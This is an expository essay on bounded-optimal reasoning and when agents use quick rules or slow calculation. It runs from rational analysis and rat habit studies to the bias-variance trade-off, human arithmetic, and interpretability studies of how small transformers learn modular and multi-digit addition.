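Economists and philosophers have traditionally called an agent rational if it always takes the action with the highest expected value. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that no real agent can do this outside trivial problems, because choosing an action takes time. AI researchers often settled for programs that eventually find the action that would have been right when they started. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. An agent could instead first work out the best way to think about each decision, but this is often harder than the decision itself.

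Russell and Subramanian therefore proposed judging whole programs instead of single actions. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best, on average over the situations the agent will meet, out of all the programs its hardware can run. In symbols, for a machine *M* and a set of environments **E**, it runs

*l*<sub>opt</sub> = the program *l*, among those *M* can run, with the highest value *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**)

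A real agent can always meet this standard, since it only has to do as well as the best program it can run. A chess program that searched every game to its end would choose perfect moves but lose on time, so a program that quickly finds decent moves is better by this standard.

They then worked out the best program for a simple kind of agent. It has several procedures, each with a fixed running time and an average quality, and it runs some of them in a fixed order. When it has to act, it uses the answer from the best procedure it has finished. If the agent knows its deadline, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If there is no deadline but each second of delay lowers the value of the result by the same amount, the best program runs only the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. If the deadline is uncertain, it can be better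 to run a quick procedure first and slower ones afterwards.

Suppose the quick rule in the example takes half a second, the calculation takes two seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next four seconds. The quick rule alone gives a right answer in time on 79% of questions. The calculation alone does so on 50%, because half the time the deadline comes first. Running the quick rule and then the calculation gives a right answer in time on 82%.

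In Russell and Subramanian's result for fixed time costs, each procedure is described only by its average quality, and the agent cannot inspect a question and skip the slow step. The agent in the table above can do this, which is why it does best with both methods even though every second has the same time cost. An agent can have a reason to keep both methods because it doesn't know how long it has, or because questions differ in ways it can detect.

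Russell and Subramanian illustrated the first reason with a simulated mail sorter that reads postcodes. The machine must send each letter to a bin or reject it before the next one arrives, which may happen at any moment. They assumed 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40, whose accuracy rose steeply with running time and then levelled off. At the arrival rate that suited both designs best, about six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. Because the accuracy curve was assumed, the 7% illustrates the principle and is not an estimate for real sorting machines.

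Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to people. On their definition, the best heuristic for a situation is the one, among those a given brain can carry out, that maximises

expected value of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources used

By using those resources, the person gives up what they could have achieved with them elsewhere. For the agent in the example, the comparison is between 0.9*V* and 0.999*V* − 2*c*.

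A person who had to solve this problem before every decision would need a calculation to decide whether to calculate. Lieder and Griffiths avoid this regress by supposing that evolution, childhood development and learning have already largely solved the problem, so that people usually have a suitable rule available. They accept that people may still use heuristics to choose between the rules they have.

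Their method starts with a description of the problem a person has to solve. The researcher assumes a set of basic mental operations, such as counting or recalling, each taking some amount of time or effort, and derives the procedure that makes the best use of them. The researcher then compares the procedure's predictions with what people do and revises the assumptions if the two don't match. Belousov and colleagues derived their simulated ball-catcher from a similar analysis.

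The revisions are also a weakness, because a researcher who is free to choose how heavily a model penalises computation can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Measuring that penalty independently would make a good fit more convincing. Lieder and Griffiths say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they report one result in which people fall short. In a standard model of decisions such as whether more dots are moving left or right, people add up evidence until the total for one side passes a threshold. Researchers have calculated the threshold that earns the most reward per second, and people wait for more evidence than that.

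Under this framework, the best number of methods for an agent may be more or fewer than two. *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, by Milli, Lieder and Griffiths, finds that the number depends on how variable the environment is and how hard it is to decide which method to use. Each additional method suits some situations better but makes that decision take longer. Their earlier paper, *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?* (2017), finds that when two methods are best, one is fast and error-prone and the other is slow and accurate.

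### How a brain might choose between habit and planning

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed that the brain chooses between quick rules and slow calculation by estimating how uncertain each method's answer is and using the less uncertain one.

In a series of experiments, researchers train hungry rats to press a lever and then enter a food magazine, where they find a pellet. The researchers then make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness, and test whether the rats still press the lever. No pellets arrive during the test, so the rats can't learn anything new about what pressing leads to. Rats with moderate training press much less than before, but rats with extensive training keep pressing even though they no longer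 want the food.

Daw and colleagues explain the first result by planning. The rat has learned that pressing the lever delivers food and that entering the magazine then obtains it, which amounts to a very small world model. The value of an action comes from searching forward through this model:

value of an action = sum, over the situations it may lead to, of (probability of that situation) × (value of the best action there)

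The search ends at the pellet, so if the pellet is now worth nothing, the rat can work out that pressing the lever is worth nothing too, and it doesn't have to press the lever again to find out.

A rat with a habit relies instead on a cached value, a single stored number for how much reward an action eventually brings. The rat can look up this number without any search. But the number contains no information about what the reward was, so it stays the same when the rat no longer wants the pellets.

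Cached values also take longer to learn. Suppose a pellet is worth 1, both actions start with a value of zero, and each experience moves an action's value halfway towards the value of what comes next. On the first trial, the value of entering the magazine rises to 0.5, but the value of pressing the lever stays at zero because entering the magazine was still worth zero when the lever was pressed. On the second trial, the value of pressing rises to 0.25. The reward's effect therefore spreads back one action per trial. In the planning system, a single experience changes the model and so affects every value that depends on it.

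In the simulations by Daw and colleagues, the planning system and the habit system each produce a range of possible values for an action, and the variance of that range measures the system's uncertainty. The simulated rat uses the average from whichever system has the smaller variance. Planning is more certain early in training, when the rat has little experience. But each step of the planning search adds some error, which represents the shortcuts a brain must take when there are many possible futures. After enough training, the habit system's cached value for pressing the lever becomes more certain than the planned value, so the rat acts from habit.

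The model also accounts for two exceptions. Entering the magazine is only one step from the food, so searching adds little error and planning continues to control behavior. If the rat can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, it has less experience with each action. The simulated rat gives old experience less weight because it assumes the world may change, so its cached values never become certain enough to replace planning. Real rats remain sensitive to the food's loss of value in both cases, though Daw and colleagues consider the evidence on magazine entry less persuasive.

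Brain lesions suggest that the two systems are at least partly separate. When researchers damage the dopamine supply to the dorsolateral striatum, even extensively trained rats press less for unwanted food. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex keep pressing for it even after moderate training. These experiments are better evidence that there are two systems than that the brain uses uncertainty to choose between them. Daw and colleagues built their model to explain results they already knew and compared it with the data only qualitatively. They acknowledge that there is limited evidence about where the brain compares the two systems' uncertainty.

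In this model, habit takes control when it is expected to be more accurate, regardless of how much effort it saves. Kool et al. (2018) emphasise that planning inevitably takes more time and resources than looking up a stored value. If both systems were almost certain of the same answer, a rat would save effort by using the habit, even if the habit's estimate had slightly larger variance. Daw and colleagues suggest that an agent could account for this effort by weighing, at each step, the likely benefit of searching further against the time and resources required. It could also search part of the way and use stored values for the rest.

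### When the quick rule is also more accurate

The argument that agents use quick rules to save time and effort depends on the assumption that slower methods give better answers. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that this is sometimes true, but not always. They think people would often do well to use simple rules even with unlimited time and information.

Their case rests partly on the comparison between simple rules and multiple regression described earlier. Besides the rule that stops at the first useful cue, the 20 studies included tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, weighting them equally. Regression fitted the training data better than tallying did but was worse at predicting new cases. Experienced decision theorists had not expected simple rules to do so well. When Gigerenzer's team asked them, they usually guessed that the one-cue rule would do 5 to 10 percentage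 points worse than regression.

Statisticians explain such results by dividing a method's average squared error into parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + unavoidable noise

Bias is the error that remains after averaging a method's answers over many possible samples of data. Variance measures how much the answers change from one sample to another. Ignoring a relevant cue introduces some bias. Estimating a weight for every cue may avoid bias, but with little data the weights will partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. *Heuristics and the bias-variance trade-off* gives the example of a model of school drop-out rates that includes the school colours. The colours may seem to improve the model on the schools used to build it, but they make its predictions for other schools worse.

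Suppose a café owner wants to know how much more the café earns on a sunny day than on a dull one. The true difference is £30, but takings also vary for other reasons, so comparing one sunny day with one dull day gives an estimate with a standard deviation of £100. If the owner ignores the weather and assumes a difference of zero, the squared error is 30² = 900, all of it bias. Averaging the differences from five pairs of days removes the bias, but the variance is 100²/5 = 2,000. With 20 pairs, the variance falls to 500. Ignoring the weather is the better method until the owner has about 11 pairs.

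Tallying succeeds for the same reason. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite early work in which it did well when the cues predicted the outcome only moderately and were correlated with one another, and when there were no more than ten examples per cue. Regression is unlikely to estimate the right weights in those conditions.

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love accept that simple rules can beat regression, but argue that, computing effort aside, discarding information is never optimal. A Bayesian method starts with a prior, a statement of which answers are plausible before seeing the data, and adjusts it as data arrive. In their view, a heuristic does well because it behaves like a method with a good prior.

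The café shows how this works. Suppose the owner begins with the belief that the difference is probably within about £30 of zero, in either direction. The Bayesian estimate then multiplies the average from the data by

prior variance / (prior variance + sampling variance) = 900 / (900 + 2,000) ≈ 0.31

With five pairs of days, this estimate has an expected squared error of about 621, compared with 900 for ignoring the weather and 2,000 for using the observed difference unadjusted. If the owner were almost certain beforehand that the difference was zero, the prior variance and the multiplier would both be close to zero, and the Bayesian method would be nearly the same as the rule that ignores the weather.

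Parpart and her co-authors prove a result of this kind for decisions with several cues. Their earlier abstract, *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference*, describes two Bayesian models based on forms of regression that limit the size of the weights. As the priors become more extreme, the models become equivalent to tallying and to the rule that stops at the first useful cue.

The two sides therefore disagree less about which method to use than about why it works. The intermediate estimate in the café has a lower error than either extreme only because the owner's prior was reasonable. It also takes more work, so an agent with limited time might still prefer to ignore the weather. The right choice changes with experience, since the best rule after five pairs of days is no longer the best after 20. The variance argument applies only where an agent has to estimate something from limited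 data, which column addition does not require.

### Estimating, remembering and working out sums

Arithmetic is good for studying both kinds of method in people because the right answer is always known. A person asked to add 47 and 38 can say "about 90" almost at once or take longer to get 85.

Dehaene, Spelke and colleagues (1999), in *Sources of Mathematical Thinking*, found that exact and approximate arithmetic depend on partly different abilities. People learn exact arithmetic in a particular language, and what they learn transfers poorly to another language or to sums they have not practised. Brain scans show that it activates networks involved in associating words. Approximate arithmetic does not depend on the language of training. It relies on a sense of how big a number is and uses areas in both parietal lobes that also process visual and spatial information.

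This division differs from the one between quick rules and slow calculation, because an exact answer can also be quick. A person who answers "56" to 7 × 8 is usually remembering it. People have at least three ways to do arithmetic: they can estimate the answer, remember it or work it out. They can also use an estimate to check an answer they remembered or worked out. Someone who adds 47 and 38 but forgets to carry, writing both digits of 15 to get 715, can see that the answer is far too large.

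Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, explains how practice can replace calculation with memory. Each time a person solves a problem, they store a separate record of the solution. When the problem comes up again, recall and calculation run at the same time, and the person gives whichever answer comes first. More practice creates more records, so at least one is more likely to come to mind quickly.

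Suppose calculating an answer takes three seconds, and the time to retrieve any single record follows an exponential distribution with an average of ten seconds. The first of *n* records then arrives after 10/*n* seconds on average. Retrieval finishes before calculation about 26% of the time with one record and about 95% of the time with ten. The person never has to choose a method, and practice shortens the average response time along a smooth curve. Logan's theory predicts that this curve is a power function, in which equal percentage increases in practice bring roughly equal percentage reductions in the time that practice can save.

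In 1997, Rickard tested this prediction in two experiments with made-up arithmetic problems. People had switched completely to memory by about the 60th time they saw each problem. Their response times did not follow a power function overall, but they followed one on trials where people calculated and another on trials where they remembered, as expected if people used only one method per trial. Rickard concluded that the results did not support Logan's theory and proposed an alternative based on limits of attention. If people must commit to one method at the start, they need a signal for choosing it after all, such as how familiar the problem looks.

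The practised arithmetician and the overtrained rat have both replaced a calculation with a stored result. Storing results is safest when the same problems recur and the facts don't change, as with 7 × 8 = 56. The rat's stored value can become wrong when the food loses its appeal. In Rickard's experiments, learning was highly specific to the problems people had practised, so they would have had to calculate the answers to new ones.

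### Networks that search, write out steps or call a calculator

Engineers have built the same division of labour into artificial systems. A typical game-playing network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. A program can play the most probable move immediately, after a single pass through the network. It can also use the network in a search, trying out moves and replies on an internal copy of the board.

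Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B a probability of 30%. Without a search, the program plays A. With a search, it examines the opponent's replies to each move and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. If the strongest reply to A leaves the program with a 20% chance of winning and the strongest reply to B leaves it with 55%, the program plays B. The network's weights are the same in both cases, and the program finds the better move by running the network many times instead of once.

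Daw and colleagues described this combination, in which an agent searches part of the way and uses stored values beyond that point. The search applies the rules of the game exactly, but its answer is approximate unless it reaches the end of the game. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 ways to play the next four moves, counting both sides. Many programs therefore use the network's move probabilities to decide which lines to explore. The slow search then depends on the fast network both for that choice and for judging the positions where the search stops.

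When the time available is uncertain, some game programs search one move ahead, then two, then three, and so on, so that they always have a move ready if they must stop. Russell and Subramanian mention this technique as a simple example of a procedure whose answer improves with more time.

A language model has similar options. If someone asks for 48 × 37 and the model replies "1,776" directly, it has only the few passes that produce the answer, and a network can compute only so much in one pass. The model can also write that 48 × 30 is 1,440 and 48 × 7 is 336, then add them to get 1,776. Later passes can use these results, so the model doesn't have to do the whole multiplication at once, but it may need thirty or more passes instead of one or two.

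A model that writes out the steps of an exact algorithm can still be unreliable. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step calculation without a mistake only 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 98% of the time. This is why the calculation in the opening example was not right every time.

With a calculator, the model only has to write the calculation in an agreed format. Software outside the model recognises the request, runs the calculator and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The arithmetic is now exact, but the model can still copy a number wrongly, choose the wrong operation for a word problem, or fail to use the calculator when it should. For a calculation as small as 2 + 3, using the calculator may not be worth the time.

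All these systems need a way to decide when to use the slower method. In some, the user or the developer sets how much computation to spend. In others, a separate program sorts the questions, or the model itself produces more or fewer steps. The decision can depend on the probability the model assigns to its quick answer. The system can also generate several quick answers and start a longer calculation only if they differ. Generating five answers takes five times as much computation as generating one, so this check makes sense only when the slow method takes far more than that.

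Calculating too rarely or too often can remove most of the benefit of choosing when to calculate. In the opening example, an agent that calculated on exactly the hard questions earned 9.44 per question, compared with 9.00 if it never calculated. If it missed half of the hard questions, it would earn 9.22. If it caught all of them but also calculated on a quarter of the easy ones, it would earn only 9.08.

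The signal's probabilities also have to match how often the quick rule is right. At *V*/*c* = 10, the agent should calculate when the rule's chance of being right is below about 80%. A model that assigns 90% to answers that are right only 70% of the time would skip worthwhile calculations. The developer can detect this error by checking past answers against the truth, and can then adjust the threshold.

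An agent that decides when to calculate has to estimate how much the calculation would improve its quick answer, as well as how likely that answer is to be wrong. Daw and colleagues distinguish uncertainty, which is ignorance that more information could reduce, from risk, which remains even when the probabilities are known. A model asked whether a fair coin will land heads should give each answer a probability of 50%, and further calculation won't improve its guess. But if it gives two possible answers to 48 × 37 a probability of 50% each, it has a good reason to work out the product.

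## Small networks that learn an exact formula

Modular addition works like a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock because the numbers start again after 12. In addition modulo 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then return to 0, so 60 + 70 gives 17 instead of 130. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers to add, so a network could memorise every answer, and researchers can check every answer it gives.

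In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on exact problems like this. They found that a network often answered all its training questions correctly but failed on unseen ones until it had trained for much longer. This late and fairly sudden improvement became known as grokking.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. The network, a transformer with one attention block and one 512-neuron MLP block, took two numbers and an equals sign as input. Each number had its own token, so nothing in the input indicated that 17 comes after 16. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, using all of them at every step. It had memorised these after about 1,400 steps, but its accuracy on the other 70% stayed low until about step 10,000, when it rose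 to nearly 100%.

### Addition as rotation

The network had learned to place each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/113, and the network stores the point's coordinates, which are the cosine and sine of that angle. Researchers call this a Fourier feature. With *k* = 1, consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle, about 3.2 degrees apart. With *k* = 14, each step is 14 times as long, so the numbers go round the circle once every 8.07 steps or so. The numbers 3, 11 and 19 land in almost the same place, so a number's position on this circle roughly indicates its remainder after division by 8.

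Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/113, the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum are

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

These formulas multiply something that depends on *a* by something that depends on *b*. An attention block can do this, because it multiplies the information it takes from a token by a weight that itself depends on the tokens. The MLP block completes the calculation. The network then compares the result with each candidate answer *c*, using a third formula of the same type:

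cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*) = cos *w*(*a* + *b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a* + *b*) sin *wc*

For a given *c*, cos *wc* and sin *wc* are constants, and the network stores them in its output weights. It adds up the results for its frequencies, so apart from a constant multiplier for each frequency, the score of a candidate is

score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The right answer makes *a* + *b* − *c* equal to 0 or 113, which is a whole number of turns on every circle, so each cosine is 1, its maximum. Every wrong answer gives a cosine below 1 on every circle, so one frequency would be enough in principle.

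With a single frequency, the highest-scoring wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.9985, only 0.0015 less than the right answer. With *k* = 30, the right answer scores 1.10 more than its neighbours, but an answer off by 4 still scores 0.93 and one off by 49 scores 0.9985. Because 113 is prime, changing the frequency only rearranges the numbers around the circle, so some wrong answer always scores just 0.0015 less than the right one.

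Different frequencies have different close rivals, however. The network studied by Nanda and colleagues used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Giving each the same weight produces these scores:

| Error in the answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
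| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest total for a wrong answer is 2.59, for an error of 16, so the right answer leads by 2.41 instead of 0.0015.

The size of the lead matters because the network turns scores into probabilities by multiplying them by a constant and exponentiating. For the right answer to be 100 times as probable as the next most probable answer, the constant would have to be about 3,000 with one frequency, but only about 1.9 with these five. A large constant requires large weights, which the training method penalised.

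Each cosine gives some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, but the sum of the cosines is highest at the right answer for all 12,769 pairs. The same formula applies at every frequency and to every pair, unlike the narrow rules in a bag of heuristics.

### Checking that the network uses the formula

A circular pattern in the weights could be a by-product of something else, so Nanda and colleagues checked each step of the calculation. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies possible with 113 numbers were prominent in the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens, and the later parts of the network used five of those six. The neurons' activations contained the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*) for each of the five frequencies, and the formula accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in each case. Most neurons specialised in one frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons,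 a simple expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation.

The researchers then removed frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss substantially, removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%. They also deleted only the ten directions in the neurons' output that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies. The network then did worse than if it had given all 113 answers the same probability.

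These interventions are the strongest evidence, because a network that contained the formula alongside its real method would have kept working after the last one. The account is incomplete, since the sum of cosines explained only 95% of the variation in the scores and about 15% of the neurons did not fit the single-frequency description well. But the network improved when the researchers removed what the formula did not explain, so the remainder was probably noise or left over from memorisation.

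Four more networks that started from different random weights learned the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. The formula also described most networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with other amounts of data, two layers or other prime moduli, but it fitted some less well. In one network trained on 80% of the pairs, it explained only 64% of the variation in the scores, although the network was almost always right.

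### What happens during grokking

Because the researchers knew the formula, they could look for it earlier in training, before it affected the test results. They measured the loss of saved copies of the network on the training questions after removing the five frequencies. If the network was answering from memory, removing them should change the loss very little.

During the first 1,400 steps, removing the five frequencies that the formula uses made little difference, so the network was memorising. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the network kept answering the training questions correctly and the others badly. But removing the frequencies did more and more damage, which means that the network was increasingly using the formula even for questions it had already memorised. From step 9,400 to about step 14,000, its weights shrank quickly and its loss on unseen questions dropped. The formula had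 been developing for thousands of steps before this sudden improvement, which happened mainly because the memorised answers stopped interfering with it.

The shrinking comes from weight decay, a common addition to gradient descent that reduces every weight slightly at each step. In this experiment the reduction was 0.1% per step, so a weight that did not help lower the loss would shrink by almost two-thirds in 1,000 steps. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the network never grokked. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network ends up using the formula because it needs smaller weights than thousands of memorised answers do.

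The amount of training data also mattered. Networks trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs had not generalised after 40,000 steps. Those trained on 30% to 50% grokked, and those trained on 60% or more learned to answer seen and unseen questions at about the same time. Grokking therefore happens in a middle range, where there is enough data for the network to learn the formula eventually, but not as quickly as it learns the training answers.

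Researchers have since followed this process in simpler networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also divides grokking into three stages, in two-layer networks, and finds that weight decay cleans up the set of circles by removing unneeded frequencies. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines networks whose input weights look like square waves, switching between two values instead of varying smoothly. The researchers trained some of these networks on so many wrong answers that the networks never generalised and scored only 0.40% on the test. They then extracted the positions of the waves from these networks and used them to build idealised networks, which scored 95.8%.

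That paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm already in the weights. The result partly supports this. The positions of the waves must contain most of the information needed to add, but the original network could not use that information. The researchers turned it into right answers by supplying clean waves. Why gradient descent finds circles at all is a separate question, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) says earlier work has not fully answered it.

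Researchers still use the 2023 analysis as a reference point. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), grokking is the controlled setting where researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking a mechanism before it changes behaviour.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change to the network could produce a different method. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and used the name "Clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. In some of their networks, they fixed the attention weights so that the attention block always mixed the two numbers in the same proportions. This prevented the block from multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's, which the Clock requires.

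These networks still placed the numbers on circles, but they added by averaging the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the pairs 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1 o'clock, and their midpoints all lie on the line through the centre that points halfway between 12 and 1. The midpoints of 6 and 7, 5 and 8, and 4 and 9, which also add up to 1, lie on the same line on the other side of the centre. Every sum has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. The regions closest to each line look like pairs of opposite pizza slices, hence the name.

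The weakness of the Pizza is that some midpoints are near the centre, where all the slices meet. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is 97% of the way out to the rim, but that of 10 and 3 is only 26% of the way. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre itself, and so is that of 2 and 8, although the two sums differ. The score on each circle reflects this:

Clock: cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)

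The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as *a* and *b* approach opposite sides of the circle. In the Clock, the strength of the score does not depend on how far apart *a* and *b* are.

This difference gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the methods apart. When they kept only one circle in a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With only one circle, one such network answered 32.8% of questions correctly and failed completely when the two numbers differed by certain amounts. With all six circles it was always right, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The extra circles in this network correct errors as well as widening the right answer's lead.

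Zhong and colleagues suggest that networks tend towards the method their parts can most easily carry out. The Pizza needs absolute values, which two ordinary neurons can produce together, one passing on positive inputs and the other negative ones. The researchers varied how much the attention weights could respond to the input. Above a fairly sharp threshold, networks with circles mostly learned the Clock, and below it they mostly learned the Pizza. The threshold was higher for wider networks, which have more capacity outside the attention block.

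Many networks learned neither. Of the one-layer networks that answered every validation question correctly, only 34% represented the numbers as clean circles. Among networks with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these for later study.

### Shuffles, cosets and the Chinese remainder theorem

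Modular addition belongs to a larger family of problems that involve combining the operations in a group. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. For example, the turns of a dial with 113 positions form a group, and a turn of 60 followed by a turn of 70 has the same effect as a turn of 17. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards also form a group. Doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single shuffle, but the order matters, unlike with the dial.

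*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve all these problems with a generalised version of the Clock. A rotation can be written as a matrix, a grid of numbers that transforms points in space. Every finite group has a set of matrices that combine in the same way as its operations. On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two matrices and scores each candidate answer by how well it matches the product.

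The evidence for this was much stronger for modular addition than for other groups. For addition modulo 113, the formula explained between 95% and 98% of the variation in the networks' scores. It explained 59% for one network trained on shuffles of five cards, and between 46% and 68% for three networks trained on the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon. All the networks were almost perfectly accurate, so they must have been doing something systematic that the formula did not describe.

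In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on shuffles and reached a different conclusion. They found that the networks sort shuffles into cosets, which are classes of equal size whose members share a property. For example, sorting the 120 shuffles of five cards by where the top card ends up gives five classes of 24. If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place, and the second moves the card in third place to the bottom, the combined shuffle must be in the class that sends the top card to the bottom. Doing the same for the other cards leaves only one possible shuffle. This method is also exact, and it does not multiply matrices.

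By 2024, networks seemed to use one method for shuffles and at least two for modular addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the modular addition methods are versions of a single method based on the Chinese remainder theorem.

The theorem lets a person replace one modular sum with several smaller ones. One example is 50 + 60 modulo 91, where 91 = 7 × 13. Dividing by 7 leaves remainders of 1 and 4, which add up to 5. Dividing by 13 leaves 11 and 8, which add up to 19, or 6 modulo 13. The answer is 19, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 5 when divided by 7 and 6 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave 5 when divided by 7 form a coset, as do those that leave 6 when divided by 13, and the answer is the one number in both cosets.

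This can't work exactly modulo 113, because 113 is prime. But a circle with *k* = 14 nearly groups the numbers by their remainder when divided by 8. If a neuron on that circle responds most strongly when the answer is 40, it responds almost as strongly to 32 and 48, a little less to 24 and 56, and so on. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of answers an approximate coset. A neuron on another circle picks out a different set, and adding up the outputs of many neurons gives the right answer the highest score. The five columns of the table above narrow down the answer in the same way as the remainders for 7 and 13, except that their sets are approximate.

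McCracken and colleagues also calculated how many frequencies a network needs, and found that the number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four randomly chosen frequencies for the modulus 113 give at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. For a modulus of one million, 12 frequencies are enough. This matches the handful of frequencies that researchers have found in most of these networks. However, networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the input use every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

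To test the theory, they trained transformers and plain networks with one to four layers and fitted simple waves to the neurons. Replacing the neurons in the plain networks with these waves kept accuracy at 100%. Neurons in the first layer looked much the same whether the network used the Clock, the Pizza or no attention. Networks trained on addition modulo 66, which has smaller factors, tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

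McCracken and colleagues found that the Clock and the Pizza carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level, much as two programs can search a maze in the same order while storing the list of places to visit differently. The two still differ in their intermediate steps, and they still fail differently when a researcher removes all but one circle. The claim about groups in general is weaker, because it rests on modular addition and shuffles, and they present it as a conjecture for the groups in between.

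### Carrying digits from left to right

Ordinary addition of long numbers has far too many questions to memorise. There are 10 billion ways to pair two five-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros. Unlike in modular addition, a carry in the last column can also change the first digit of the answer, as in 99,999 + 1. People deal with this by working from right to left, but a transformer that writes its answer from left to right has to produce the first digit before the others.

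Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on 1.8 million five-digit sums and found that it handled each digit of the answer almost separately. For a middle digit, one part of the attention block added the two digits in its column. A second part checked the column to the right for a carry, or for a sum of 9, which would pass on a carry from further right. A third checked one column beyond that. Disabling the part that added the digits raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez think the MLP block then looks up the digit in a memorised table of 60 combinations, but they did not prove this by experiment.

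A method that looks only two columns to the right can't be exact. Quirke and Barez predicted that the network would fail when a carry had to travel further, and it did, on sums such as 445 + 555. Such sums are rare among random questions, so the network was still right about 99% of the time.

For *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 small models to add, subtract or do both with numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Most of the models had two or three layers. The training data included extra examples with long chains of carries. Twenty-nine of the models made fewer than ten mistakes on a million test questions.

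They also describe an exact method for adding from left to right. The method first labels each column as certain to produce a carry, certain not to, or uncertain because its digits add up to 9. An uncertain column then takes the label of the column to its right. For 555 + 448, the method works as follows.

| Column | Sum modulo 10 | Carry from this column alone | Carry once resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
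| Hundreds: 5 + 4 | 9 | Uncertain | Yes |
| Tens: 5 + 4 | 9 | Uncertain | Yes |
| Units: 5 + 8 | 3 | Yes | Yes |

The resolved carry from the hundreds gives the first digit, 1. The hundreds and tens each sum to 9, and adding a carry turns each into 0. The units digit is 3, so the answer is 1003.

Quirke and colleagues derived this method from observing the models, then searched all the accurate ones for its parts. In the 27 accurate models that could add, they found a component for each required step, positioned where it could perform that step. The models differed in which components performed a given step, and some had spare copies.

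For four models, they also used activation patching to follow the carries. Replacing only the information about the deciding carry changed exactly the digits of the answer that depended on it. In a separate test on a five-digit model, they kept the 48 of 152 components they had identified and replaced the output of the rest with averages. The model retained 94% of its normal accuracy, but none when they kept 48 random components instead. A harsher version of the test left it with 62%, so the list of components probably omits some that matter.

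The method is exact for numbers of any length, but the models still make a few errors in a million. Testing all 10 billion questions is much harder than testing all 12,769, so it is hard to tell whether these errors are occasional slips in the right procedure or come from a rare kind of sum that the network cannot do. The second can happen, since the earlier one-layer network was 99% accurate but could not do a whole class of sums.

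### How far the results extend

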